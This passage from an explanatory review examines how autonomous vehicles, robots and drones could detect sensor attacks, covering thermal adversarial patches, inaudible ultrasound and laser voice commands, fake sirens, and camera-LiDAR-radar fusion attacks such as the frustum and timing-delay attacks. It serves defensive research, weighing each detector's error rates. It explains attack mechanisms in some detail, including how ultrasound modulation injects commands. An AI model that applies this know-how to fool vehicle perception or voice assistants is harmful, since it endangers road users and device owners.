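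This check is plausible, but neither they nor Hu and colleagues tested it, so their papers give no error rates. Its false alarms would come mostly from ordinary detection mistakes. If the thermal model missed one in 20 of the people the ordinary camera detected, a car passing 200 pedestrians an hour would raise ten false alarms an hour. In the dark, the ordinary camera may detect nobody, which leaves nothing to compare.

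The vehicle could instead brake for any person either camera detects, without deciding whether there is an attack. But then it would also brake for a projected image of a pedestrian.

Some patches defeat the comparison by fooling both cameras at once. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a patch that does this through its colours. A learned model predicts how each colour will look in the thermal image, and an optimisation program chooses colours that fool both cameras. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *MEC-Patch* that attacks based on temperature differences depend on sunlight, wind and other conditions. Their patch, which targets vehicle detection, combines materials with different colours and emissivities. For example, polished aluminium with a dark coating can look black to an ordinary camera while keeping an emissivity of about 0.15.

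Huang and colleagues report that the patch deceives detectors that use both images, but the abstract describes only simulated scenes. The simulation also leaves out reflected heat, because the researchers expect emission to dominate. By their formula, a ceramic with an emissivity of 0.90 sends the camera six times as much radiation as the aluminium. If both materials are at 20 °C and the surroundings are at 15 °C, the ceramic sends only about 5% more once reflection is included. A surface that reflects a cold sky would show more contrast, but the simulation may still exaggerate the effect.

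A patch designed to fool two cameras may also be less effective against each one. In a test by Chen and colleagues on thermal images alone, an earlier joint patch succeeded 21.3% of the time and their own attack 81.2%, though they were promoting their method. Research on joint attacks continues, for example in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026).

### Does the heat pattern fit a human body?

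A thermal image of a person with a cold patch may still show a warm head, hands and legs. An attack detector could look for these warm body parts around a cold area with sharp edges. It would have to search the image itself, because a successful attack leaves the person detector with no "person" box to examine.

The closest published method is a way of training models. In *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that the brightness of people and cars in thermal images changes with the weather, but their order from darkest to brightest is usually stable. They train models to make predictions that fit this order. For one model, average robustness was 9.0% better than with the next-best method.

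An alarm that only checks whether this order has changed would probably miss cold patches. If a person has a brightness of 200, the background has a brightness of 100, and a patch with a brightness of 20 covers 30% of the body, the person's average brightness falls to 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 20 = 146. That is still above the background, so the alarm wouldn't go off.

Temperature variation within the outline is more revealing. The measure of local temperature changes used to train DIFFender could serve as a test for attacks, but the paper uses it only to improve repairs and gives no alarm threshold or error rate. Real clothing also produces cold areas, such as the panels of an open jacket on either side of a warm chest, or the strip a shoulder bag leaves across the body.

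### Does the heat change as it should?

Tracking a person's apparent temperature over time could expose a low-emissivity patch, because the patch reflects heat from its surroundings. If someone wearing the surface from the first example, with an emissivity of 0.3, walks from surroundings at −10 °C to surroundings at 10 °C, the patch's apparent temperature rises from about 5 °C to 17 °C, while that of bare skin rises by less than 1 °C. A sudden change in the pattern on AdvDyn's array would be another warning sign.

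This test is also only a possibility, and the UPPA and AdvDyn papers give no error rates for it. A metal bicycle frame or a foil blanket would also reflect its surroundings, so the detector would need to distinguish such objects from a patch. The wearer could also switch the array while out of the camera's view. UPPA's patches would be harder to catch because they hold a steady temperature for hours and, if their surface has a high emissivity, reflect little of their surroundings.

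## Microphones: injected commands and false sirens

Vehicles and robots use microphones to take voice commands, detect emergency sirens and locate sounds. In most cars, voice commands control music, phone calls or navigation, so a false command may change the route but doesn't steer the car. A false command may also make a robot move if it obeys spoken instructions. Li and colleagues describe speech recognition as critical for voice-based interaction with robots. A siren can make an automated car pull over or stop. Most of the tests below concern voice commands, so there is less evidence on the other uses, which affect a car's motion more.

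### A command hidden in ultrasound

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used the small squared term in a microphone's output to give voice assistants commands that people can't hear. If *m* is the recorded command, the attacker uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone:

x = (1 + m)·cos(ωt).

Squaring this signal gives

x² = (1 + m)²·(1 + cos 2ωt)/2.

The microphone's filter removes the part at the very high frequency 2ω, which leaves

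(1 + m)²/2 = 1/2 + m + m²/2.

The constant 1/2 makes no sound. The *m* term is the command, now at ordinary speech frequencies, and *m*²/2 is a by-product that a detector can look for.

DolphinAttack tested inaudible voice commands on 16 devices with seven speech recognition systems between them, and the attack worked on nearly all of them. One was an Audi Q3, whose navigation system accepted a command from up to 10 cm away. The attack's greatest range on any device was 1.75 m. An Apple Watch recognised the command to turn on airplane mode every time with office noise in the background, but only 30% of the time with street noise.

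Other attacks reached further. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), an independent study, reports an 80% success rate against an Amazon Echo at 2 m. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in a later paper with the same main title, extended the range to about 7.6 m with 61 small loudspeakers. Ning, He and colleagues (2025) needed only 12 loudspeakers in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* and reported an average success rate of 76% at 8.85 m.

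Closed windows may limit an attack on a car's microphones more than range does. Roy and colleagues could not attack a device inside a house with its doors and windows closed, and Ning and colleagues also name solid obstacles as a major difficulty. An attacker on the pavement would probably need an open window or a microphone mounted outside the vehicle.

### Looking for the squared term

The DolphinAttack paper trained a simple classifier on ten recordings of the phrase "Hey Siri" and tested it on 14 others, seven of them attacks and seven normal. The classifier got all 14 right. With so few samples, the true recall could be as low as about 60% and the false positive rate as high as about 40%.

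Roy and colleagues built a detector, LipRead, that looks for the by-product *m*²/2 directly. For a single tone of strength *a* and frequency *f*, the by-product is

m²/2 = a²/4 + (a²/4)·cos(4πft).

The first part rises and falls with the loudness of the voice. Loudness changes slowly, so this part appears at very low frequencies, where a human voice has almost no energy. The second part has twice the tone's frequency and blends in with the other speech sounds.

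At first, the researchers measured only the power below 50 Hz. Fans, air conditioners and wind also produce low-frequency sound, so this caused false alarms, and a quiet attack left little power to detect. LipRead therefore adds two tests. The first checks whether the low-frequency power rises and falls with the voice's fundamental frequency, which a fan's hum would not do. The second compares the recording's highest peaks with its lowest troughs. These are roughly balanced in normal speech, but the attack's by-product is never negative, so it makes the peaks larger.

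An attacker can add noise to hide the match with the voice, but the noise raises the low-frequency power, which is also a sign of an attack. Roy and colleagues consider it almost impossible to cancel the by-product with an opposite signal, because the attacker doesn't know exactly how each frequency will change on its way to the microphone. They tried 4,000 altered attacks while designing the detector, and four kinds of added noise had little effect on its final performance.

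Across all attacks, LipRead had a recall of 98% and a precision of 97%. The recordings contained seven hours of attacks and five hours of normal commands. If the test used them in that proportion, the false positive rate was about 4%, so a driver who gave 20 commands a day would have nearly one rejected every day. Precision fell somewhat in very loud surroundings, which matters in a moving car because of wind and road noise.

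LipRead was supposed to work on any device without retraining. Ning and colleagues rebuilt it and ran 30 trials on each of nine phones in a quiet laboratory. Its success rate was above 90% on five phones but below 63.3% on the other four, which included the iPhone 14 Pro. Ning and colleagues were presenting an attack, so a weak detector suited their argument, but differences between the phones' microphones are a plausible cause of the uneven results. A car manufacturer that chooses its own microphones could at least calibrate the detector for them.

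### Comparing the loudness at several microphones

Air also absorbs ultrasound more strongly than speech, and ultrasound's short waves don't bend well around objects. At 25 kHz the wavelength is 1.4 cm, so a microphone on the far side of a smart speaker 10 cm wide receives much less of the signal. Speech at 500 Hz has a wavelength of 69 cm and passes around the speaker with little loss.

*EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to detect inaudible commands. It measures the power of the recorded command at each microphone, then calculates the gap between the loudest and quietest channels, the spread across all channels, and the similarity between the frequency content of two channels. A classifier uses these three numbers to classify whether the command arrived as ultrasound.

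The researchers built a cylinder with five microphones and a phone-sized box with three, because commercial devices did not let them record from each microphone separately. EarArray detected attacks with 99% accuracy in an office and worked at distances from 30 cm to 3 m. It also identified which of four directions the attack came from, with at least 97.89% accuracy.

Three years earlier, Roy and colleagues had considered and rejected a similar check for LipRead. The check separated attacks from speech well until they aimed two ultrasonic beams at the device from opposite sides, which evened out the loudness. The two teams used different microphone layouts, so this doesn't prove that EarArray would fail. But its 99% accuracy against a single source is weak evidence of how well it would detect an attack from two.

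The thresholds would also have to change for a car. If the driver's mouth is 40 cm from one cabin microphone and 1.6 m from another, distance alone makes the voice about 12 decibels quieter at the second. On a device 10 cm wide, a difference that large would suggest ultrasound.

A car has other ways to check who is speaking. A command is suspicious if it seems to come from outside the driver's window, or if a cabin camera shows nobody's lips moving when it arrives. *Trustworthy Sensor Fusion against Inaudible Command Attacks in Advanced Driver-Assistance System* (2023) describes an earlier method for autonomous driving that detects a live speaker's breath close to the microphone. It also says that existing defences are not practical for detecting inaudible attacks in real time, and that training examples are hard to collect.

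Detecting an injected command may not stop it. *SUAD* (2025) warns that a system may respond to an alarm by switching off the microphone, which lets an attacker take voice control away from the user. One alternative is to block the ultrasound before it reaches the microphone. The iPhone 6 Plus resisted the attack well in the DolphinAttack tests, and *MetaGuardian* (2025) proposes a physical filter made of specially shaped material. Such a filter raises no alarm, so the manufacturer would not learn about attempted attacks.

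### Laser light and adversarial audio

Attackers can also reach a voice assistant without ultrasound, and the detectors above may miss these attacks. The table compares the traces that each method should leave, based on how the method works.

| Source of the command | Low-frequency by-product | Difference between microphones | Audible to people nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person speaking | No | Small on a small device | Yes |
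| Ultrasound | Yes | Large | No |
| Laser aimed at one microphone | Not from squaring an ultrasonic tone | Command at one microphone only | No |
| Adversarial audio from a loudspeaker | No | Small on a small device | Yes, but as music or noise |

An attacker can inject a command by shining a laser at a microphone and varying its brightness to match the command's waveform, which the microphone records as if it were sound. Background noise affects this attack less than it affects ultrasound attacks, according to *GhostTalk* (2022), but the attacker needs a clear line of sight. The simplest detector compares the signals from neighbouring microphones, because real speech reaches all of them. An attacker with a separate laser for each microphone might pass this comparison, but would have to aim them all. The researchers who introduced the attack also suggested covering the microphone's membrane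 with a plate or shutter that blocks light. *Trustworthy Sensor Fusion* describes both defences.

Adversarial audio is sound that a speech recogniser transcribes as a command while people hear something else, such as a song. The error arises in the learned model, not the microphone, so the detector has to examine the transcription. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) runs each recording through several recognisers. They transcribe normal speech similarly, but an attack designed for one usually produces a different text in another. With the threshold set for a false positive rate below 5%, each version of the detector found at least 99.83% of 2,400 attacks. This result is strong for attacks from 2018, but an adaptive attacker would try to fool all the recognisers at once.

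Attackers can also combine the methods. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* presents VRIFLE, which uses ultrasound to add an adversarial signal while the user is speaking, so that the recogniser misinterprets a real command. A check for moving lips or a voice from the driver's seat would not catch this, because the driver is speaking. LipRead might also miss it, since it relies on the hidden signal having the structure of a voice. *Robust detection of machine induced audio attacks* criticises existing defences for treating each attack separately, which makes them hard to combine on one device.

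### False and masked sirens

Some automated vehicles have outside microphones for recognising sirens. A typical recogniser converts the sound into a picture of its frequencies over time, and a learned model looks for the regular rise and fall in pitch. Several microphones can also give the direction. For two microphones a distance *d* apart, a sound that arrives at an angle θ from straight ahead reaches one of them later by

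Δt = d·sin θ/c,

where *c* is now the speed of sound, about 343 m/s. If the microphones are 1.5 m apart, a delay of 2.2 ms corresponds to an angle of 30°. Two microphones alone can't tell front from back, so a vehicle needs at least a third.

An attacker can imitate a siren by playing one through a loudspeaker, without ultrasound. The microphone then records a real sound, so there is no squared term to detect. An attacker could also, in principle, mask a real siren with loud noise, which is more dangerous because the vehicle might fail to make way for an ambulance. DolphinAttack, LipRead and EarArray were all tested on speech, so their error rates don't measure performance against either attack.

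The voice detectors may not work even on a siren sent by ultrasound. Roy and colleagues limit LipRead to voice signals and leave other injected sounds to future work. EarArray's principle doesn't depend on speech, but a car body is much larger than a smart speaker. At 1 kHz, a typical siren frequency, the wavelength is 34 cm, so a car 1.8 m wide casts an acoustic shadow for real sirens too, which would make them look more like attacks.

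A detector can also check how a siren changes over time. As an ambulance approaches from 200 m to 50 m on an open road, its siren should become about 12 decibels louder, and its direction should change smoothly. But an attacker can imitate the change in loudness by gradually turning up the volume, and buildings can reflect a real siren so that it seems to come from the wrong street.

A car could verify a siren by checking for flashing lights with a camera, but none of the audio studies above measured how well this works. The check would reject a loudspeaker hidden behind a hedge, but also a real ambulance around a corner, when hearing the siren is most useful. A safer rule might be to slow down and prepare to give way when the car detects only a siren, and to pull over once its camera detects the emergency vehicle. An attacker with a loudspeaker could still slow traffic but would find it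 harder to stop it.

### Sound aimed at cameras and parking sensors

Sound can also disturb sensors other than microphones. Xiao and colleagues explain that the tiny moving parts in motion sensors vibrate strongly at certain frequencies, so sound at the right pitch creates a false reading. An attack called Poltergeist uses this against camera stabilisers, which move the lens or image chip to cancel shaking. The stabiliser reacts to shaking that isn't there and blurs the image, so the object detector may miss an object or give it the wrong label.

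A vehicle could compare the stabiliser's readings with those from a motion sensor elsewhere in the car. If only the stabiliser shows strong shaking, sound is a possible cause. But a loose camera mount would produce the same difference, so a developer would have to measure the false positive rate on rough roads. An ultrasonic microphone near the camera could provide further evidence.

Parking sensors measure distance with ultrasonic echoes, as LiDAR does with light. An echo from 1 m away returns after 5.8 ms. An attacker can send a false echo that arrives earlier, or drown out the real one with continuous ultrasound. Xiao and colleagues classify the second attack as denial of service. PyCRA's silence test, which detects transmitters that keep sending while the sensor is silent, should catch the continuous ultrasound, but other cars' parking sensors would also trigger it.

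Varying the pulses at random would expose false echoes prepared in advance, but it works less well against a device attached to the bumper next to the sensor. Sound is so slow that the device could record each new pulse and replay it long before the real echo returned from an obstacle 1 m away. The copy would contain the correct pattern, so the car would have to compare the reading with a neighbouring parking sensor or a camera.

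## Sensor fusion: attacks that make several sensors agree

A projected image of a pedestrian produces no LiDAR echo, and a fake object created with laser pulses doesn't appear in the camera image. A vehicle that compares its sensors should therefore catch either attack, unless the attacker fools both sensors consistently. According to *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), this defence assumes that as long as one sensor escapes the attack, some fusion method could use it to reach the right answer. But a vehicle runs one particular fusion method, which may rely on a sensor that was attacked.

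### Where a disagreement alarm can sit

An alarm is easiest to add to late fusion. As Khan, Islam and Hasan describe it, late fusion projects each LiDAR box onto the camera image and looks for a matching camera box. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two equally tall boxes are each 80 pixels wide and one is shifted 30 pixels sideways from the other, they share 50 of the 110 pixels of width they cover, or 45%, so they would not match at a threshold of 50%. An alarm can count the boxes without a match, since each one is a disagreement between the sensors.

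Early fusion produces a single list of boxes, with no second list to compare it to. To detect an attack, the vehicle could either compare the sensors' data before merging them, for example the distance estimated from the image with the distance the LiDAR measured in the same direction, or also run a separate detector for each sensor, which takes more computation.

Some systems fall between the two. They first detect objects in the camera image, then examine only the LiDAR points inside each camera box. If the camera misses an object, the software never looks for it in the LiDAR data, so no disagreement can arise.

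### How often unattacked sensors disagree

Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 5% of the objects around a vehicle, independently of each other. Both miss a given object 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, which is a good reason to have two sensors. But exactly one of them misses an object 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. With 20 objects in view and 10 scans a second, the sensors would disagree an average of 19 times a second.

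If the system waited for three disagreements in a row about the same object, false alarms would fall to about ten a minute, assuming misses were also independent from scan to scan. But misses cluster, as other false alarms do, so the actual rate would be higher.

Better sensor combinations don't remove the problem. If both sensors miss a share *b* of the objects together, they disagree on

2 × (5% − b).

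Sensors with different weaknesses rarely miss the same object, so they complement each other well, but they also disagree more often. False detections by one sensor add to these disagreements.

A disagreement between two sensors also doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose the camera detects a pedestrian and the LiDAR doesn't. Someone may be projecting a picture onto the road, in which case the car should drive on, or deleting a real pedestrian from the LiDAR data, in which case it should brake. Both attacks produce the same detections, so the choice depends on a rule the developer set in advance. The table shows what three simple rules would do if each sensor independently misses 5% of objects.

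| Rule for reporting an object | Objects missed without an attack | Phantom in one sensor | Real object deleted from one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors detects it | 0.25% | Reported | Missed in 5% of cases |
| Both sensors detect it | 9.75% | Rejected | Always missed |
| At least two of three sensors detect it | 0.73% | Rejected | Missed in 9.75% of cases |

With two sensors, the developer has to choose between rejecting phantom objects and keeping real ones. A third sensor helps with both, as long as the attacker controls only one of the three.

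*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier frames and checking which sensor deviates from the prediction. This could resolve some conflicts between sensors, but not one over an object that was attacked from the moment it came into range.

### LiDAR points placed where the camera sees a car

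Fusion stops simple attacks. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* repeated the attack by Sun and colleagues, in which up to 200 injected LiDAR points imitate a partly hidden car. The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion models, because the camera showed no car at that position.

The same researchers then designed the frustum attack, which defeats the comparison without interfering with the camera. The box around an object in the camera image gives the object's direction but not its distance. The box extends into space as a widening pyramid with its tip cut off, called a frustum, and LiDAR points anywhere inside the frustum project onto the same box. If the attacker injects points in front of or behind a real car but within its frustum, they seem to match the camera's detection. The attacker only needs to know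 roughly where the real car is.

All eight models in the study were vulnerable, three that use only LiDAR and five that combine it with a camera. A random cloud of points worked about as well as one shaped like a car, so the attack can work even with an imprecise laser. The researchers used real equipment to show that the attack was feasible, but most of their more than 75 million trials were digital. In a simulator, the attack also worked against the tracking and control of Baidu's Apollo when they continued it over many scans.

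Some fusion models allow only one LiDAR object per camera box. If such a model accepts the false points, it drops the real car, so the car seems to have moved. This may cause emergency braking if the car appears closer than it is, or a collision if it appears farther away.

The size of the bounding box in the camera image could reveal large shifts in distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide and 30 m away is 60 pixels wide. If the LiDAR data places it at 15 m, those 60 pixels correspond to a width of 0.9 m, which is too narrow for a car. But if the attacker moves it only to 27 m, the width comes out at 1.62 m, which is plausible. This check would limit how far the attacker could move the car, but it wouldn't catch small shifts. Radar would be a better check because it measures distance directly.

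### An object that neither sensor detects

Cao and colleagues attacked the camera and LiDAR with a single object. They used its shape, because moving part of a surface changes both where LiDAR pulses land and how the surface looks in an image. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it barely affects LiDAR. Before this work, no one had shown that a laser aimed at the LiDAR could fool a camera's object detector.

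The attack starts with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. An optimisation program then adjusts the object's surface until both detectors miss it in simulated images and scans. The result looks like a slightly worn or damaged cone. The attack assumes full knowledge of the vehicle's fusion software, although objects designed for one system also worked on another about 75% of the time.

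The attacks targeted the fusion methods in Apollo and Autoware. More than 91% succeeded in tests on 100 recorded road scenes for each of three object types. A LiDAR on a real vehicle failed to detect one of the 3D-printed objects in 107 of 108 scans. When both sensors were tested together in a miniature set-up, the attacks succeeded at 85% to 90% of 20 positions. With so few positions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 99%.

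In a driving simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. A separate emergency brake with its own radar might prevent some of these crashes, but the researchers cite a study in which such brakes failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time.

A disagreement alarm does not go off here because both detectors report a clear road. The cone is still solid and returns LiDAR points, but the learned model fails to recognise them as an object. A simpler program that treats any cluster of points above the road as an obstacle might still detect the cone if it is close enough to return several points. This program would also report harmless objects, such as a plastic bag.

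Adding radar doesn't rule out attacks of this kind. Khan, Islam and Hasan report that a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues showed adversarial objects can interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at once and pass redundancy checks. A two-out-of-three vote doesn't help when all three sensors produce the same wrong result. The joint patches for ordinary and thermal cameras exploit the same weakness.

### A phantom in both sensors

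*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes creating the same phantom separately in each sensor. An infrared laser would project a figure onto the road for the camera while a second device injected a matching group of LiDAR points. Both would have to appear in the same place and within the same fusion cycle, which lasts about 100 ms. At 54 km/h the car moves 1.5 m in that time, so the attacker would have to correct the aim of both devices continuously.

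Khan and Hasan simulated the effects of both devices in 400 recorded KITTI scenes instead of building them. They pasted a picture into each image and added LiDAR points, copied from a real car or pedestrian, at the same position 20 to 40 m ahead. The perception model detected the phantom in 342 scenes (85.5%), with a success rate of 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

It is unclear how much of this success depends on fusion. The object detector was PointPillars, which Sun and colleagues had already fooled more than 80% of the time with LiDAR points alone. Khan and Hasan describe their version as part of an early-fusion system, but they report no tests of the LiDAR points or the picture alone. If the points alone had worked 85% of the time, the picture would have added nothing. A test with the picture in the wrong place would have shown whether agreement between the sensors mattered.

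The model was also not very confident in the phantom pedestrians, despite the 83% success rate. A phantom counted as a success if the model's confidence was above 0.5. The median confidence for successful phantom pedestrians was only 0.56, compared with 0.79 for phantom cars, and a threshold of 0.6 would have removed most of these pedestrians. The study shows that consistent false data can produce a phantom, but it tested no attack detector or other defence, so it does not show that a consistency check would miss one.

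### When a model relies mostly on one sensor

An attacker doesn't have to falsify every sensor if the fusion model depends mainly on one. Zhou and colleagues tested this on five models that combine a camera with radar. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each point in the image. They altered recorded data from one sensor at a time. They altered the camera data in eight ways, including the motion blur that sound can cause in a stabilised camera and the distortion from an extra lens. They altered the radar data in three ways: false distances, added points and missing points.

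The table gives the change in average precision for the object detectors and in average distance error for the other models, calculated from the study's results at the strongest settings.

| Model | Measure | Vertical motion blur in the camera | 70% of radar points removed | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Precision | −25% | −3% | −4% |
| CRN | Precision | −25% | −3% | −8% |
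| RC-PDA | Distance error | +175% | +4% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | +412% | +3% | +13% |
| DORN | Distance error | +333% | +2% | +17% |

Even the mildest vertical blur raised Cam&mmWave's distance error by 251%. False radar data had much less effect because the models use radar mainly to refine what they detect in the image. They discard radar points that don't match the image and give doubtful ones little weight. This protects them from false radar readings, but it also prevents the radar from making up for a blurred image.

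The 25% loss of precision may understate the damage, because the researchers altered only the front camera's images and the vehicles that recorded the data have six cameras. Under nearly every kind of blur, RADIANT's score stopped falling at about 0.27 and CRN's at about 0.35. These remaining scores may come largely from the other five cameras, in which case the models could have lost most objects ahead of the car.

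The small effect of the radar alterations is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the study corrupted the radar data in general ways, without a particular target. An attacker might do more damage by placing a radar phantom on an object that the camera has already detected, as in the frustum attack, but the study did not test this.

### Real data that arrives late

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, by Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, presents DejaVu, an attack that changes the timing of sensor data but not the measurements. Fusion software pairs each camera image with the LiDAR scan whose timestamp is closest. If an attacker gives an old scan a new timestamp, the software combines the current image with a scan of the scene as it was a moment ago. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, so this is digital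 tampering, not a roadside attack.

The researchers delayed recorded data and measured the effect on two object detectors and a tracker. Every score in the table is out of 100, but the tracker's score measures something different and isn't comparable with the others.

| Model and task | No delay | Camera one frame late | LiDAR one frame late | Both one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, detecting cars | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
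| MVXNet, detecting pedestrians | 87.6 | 87.6 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| BEVFusion, detecting cars | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |
| BEVFusion, detecting pedestrians | 88.1 | 85.0 | 57.2 | 25.6 |
| MMF-JDT, tracking cars | 82.1 | 72.4 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

The detectors depend mostly on LiDAR and the tracker mostly on the camera. When the camera was three frames late, the tracker's score fell by 73%, to 22.1.

Part of the drop in detection comes from strict scoring. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in a tenth of a second. If a 4 m box is out of place by that distance, it shares 2.6 m with the correct box out of a combined length of 5.4 m, an overlap of 48%. KITTI's usual rule requires 70% for cars, so this counts as a miss even though the model has found the car. BEVFusion also scores the same with a LiDAR delay of one frame as with a delay of five, which is odd because an older scan should match the scene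 less well.

Tests with complete driving software give a better idea of the danger. In a simulator, Shahriar and colleagues fed old LiDAR scans to Autoware. In one case the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The delayed scans also disturbed the car's estimate of its own position, and it hit a kerb. These are individual demonstrations without a success rate. A separate test on a small network of Raspberry Pi computers confirmed that false timestamps make standard software pair the wrong data. The researchers did not test a real vehicle.

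Comparing the sensors could expose a delay that affects only one of them, because moving objects would be in different places in the two sets of data. This doesn't work if both are equally late. With both sensors five frames behind, the tracker's score fell only from 82.1 to 80.9, although the vehicle would have been acting on data about half a second old, in which time it travels 7 m at 50 km/h.

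Shahriar and colleagues argue that existing detectors would miss the attack. PercepGuard would miss it because the objects move plausibly, and PhyScout might detect no conflict if the delay is within the normal tolerance for matching timestamps. They suggest signed timestamps from secure hardware, message counters that expose replayed data, and comparison with the vehicle's motion sensors, but they did not test any of these. A signature would also do little if the attacker controlled the computer that signs the data.

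### What consistency detectors can catch

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* describes LIFE, a detector that matches the objects the camera detects with those the LiDAR detects and checks whether distinctive points in the image fit the LiDAR distances. LIFE also predicts what each sensor should record next and compares the prediction with the actual data, which could help identify the faulty sensor.

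LIFE was tested only against LiDAR points injected without regard to the camera image. The frustum attack is harder to detect because it keeps the detected objects consistent between the camera and LiDAR. But LIFE uses a stereo camera, which can measure distance. With two lenses 50 cm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 30 m away shifts by 1,000 × 0.5/30 ≈ 17 pixels between the two images. A car 15 m away would shift by 33 pixels, so stereo images should expose a large change in distance.

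For camera and radar, Zhou and colleagues propose a residual that allows for the uncertainty of each measurement:

e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r),

where *d* is the distance according to the camera (c) or radar (r), and σ is its uncertainty. Suppose the camera estimates 30 m with an uncertainty of 3 m, and the radar measures 15 m with an uncertainty of 0.5 m. Then *e* = 15/3.5 = 4.3, a clear conflict. If the attacker also blurs the camera so that its uncertainty rises to 15 m, *e* falls to 15/15.5, or just under 1, and the conflict no longer stands out. The alarm should therefore also respond to a sudden rise in uncertainty, which fog or a dirty lens can cause too.

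Neither method is guaranteed to detect a given attack. Zhou and colleagues present their residual as a design idea and have not measured its recall or false positive rate.

### Learned weights for each sensor

Zhou and colleagues also suggest adjusting how much each sensor contributes. A small network would estimate the reliability of the camera and radar from their uncertainties and how well they agree, then give each sensor a weight, with the two weights adding up to 1. If the camera became unreliable, its weight would fall and the radar's would rise. In severe cases, the vehicle would switch to a backup model that uses mainly the other sensor.

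This would suit the camera-dependent models in their tests, which kept relying on blurred images. It would also need no yes-or-no alarm, because the weights could change gradually. But an attacker could then blind the camera to shift weight to the radar, which would give a radar phantom more influence. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a sensor under attack can still produce confident readings. They have not built or tested this system either, and they recommend that any test include kinds of attack the system was not trained on.

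### What certified fusion guarantees

*MMCert* (2024) is a certified defence, meaning that it comes with a mathematical guarantee, and describes itself as the first for models that use several kinds of input. It draws many small random samples from the inputs, runs the model on each and combines the predictions. If an attacker has changed only a small part of the data, many of the samples contain none of the changes.

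A simplified calculation shows how this leads to a guarantee. Suppose an attacker has changed 1% of the elements in each of two inputs, and each sample contains 20 elements from each input. The chance that a sample contains no changed elements is about 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, so the attacker can influence at most 33% of the votes. If 95% of the votes were correct before the attack, at least 62% still are, and the majority can't change. With 50 elements from each input, only 37% of the samples would be clean and the guarantee would fail. Smaller samples give stronger protection but leave the model with less information.

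In tests on finding the road surface in images and recognising emotions, MMCert did considerably better than randomized ablation, an earlier certified method for single inputs. These results don't show how well it would protect the detection of cars or pedestrians. MMCert is also designed to keep the answer correct during an attack, not to report the attack.

The guarantee applies only while the number of changed elements stays below a limit. A small patch or a few injected points might stay below it, but laser pulses that displace thousands of LiDAR points might not, and neither might a printed object that fills much of the view at close range. DejaVu replaces an entire scan, so no such limit can cover it.

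### Does fusion protect a vehicle?

The best argument for fusion is that it makes attacks much harder. An attacker who ignores the camera can fail more than 99% of the time, and the attacks that get around fusion need more than a false reading in one sensor. The frustum attack needs a real car in the right place, the printed cone was designed with full knowledge of the software, and DejaVu requires access to the vehicle's network. Cross-Modal Phantom would need two synchronised devices that nobody has yet built into a working attack. Zhang and colleagues describe fusion as a significant obstacle to attacks on a single sensor.

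They found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 relevant attacks on systems with fusion. Many of the other 55 might fail against a vehicle that compares its sensors, so their published success rates probably overstate the danger. But nobody can assume that fusion blocks these attacks without testing them, and Zhang and colleagues point out that fusion alone does not guarantee protection.

The measurements suggest that the number of sensors matters less than how the model uses them. In the LiDAR removal tests by Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, fusion models with a working camera still missed nearly all the pedestrians. MVXNet's car score was the same whether the camera image was current or delayed. The camera-radar models lost accuracy when the camera was blurred, even though the radar was intact. In all these cases, the second sensor provided correct information that the model didn't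 use.

A separate consistency check could use that information, but developers would have to show that it doesn't raise constant false alarms. The studies of DejaVu, Cross-Modal Phantom and camera-radar fusion measured the damage from attacks but not how often the sensors disagree in ordinary driving, which developers would need to know to set an alarm threshold.

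## Robots and drones: readings checked against the machine's own motion

A delivery robot or drone has to estimate its own position as well as the positions of the objects around it. If an attacker shifts the estimate of its own position by a few metres, the machine can leave its route even though it detects every obstacle correctly. Its motors, wheels and inertial sensors show roughly how far it has moved since the last reading, so a detector can check whether the new position is consistent with that movement.

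### How false points shift a robot's position

Many robots estimate their movement by scan matching, the step in SLAM that compares each LiDAR scan with the previous one. If a wall was 10 m ahead in the last scan and is 9.9 m ahead now, the robot has probably moved 0.1 m forward. The software pairs each point with a nearby point from the earlier scan and searches for the shift and rotation that bring the pairs closest together. It then adds this movement to the last estimated position, so errors accumulate.

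Passing cars and people produce misleading pairs of points, so the software discards pairs that are too far apart. With a limit of 1 m, a false wall that jumps 3 m between scans has little effect, but the software keeps pairs from one that moves 0.5 m per scan. Suppose 800 points on real walls indicate a forward movement of 0.1 m and 200 false points indicate 0.6 m. A simple least-squares fit gives the average, 0.2 m. The error in the estimated position then grows by 0.1 m with every scan, or 1 m per second at 10 scans a second.

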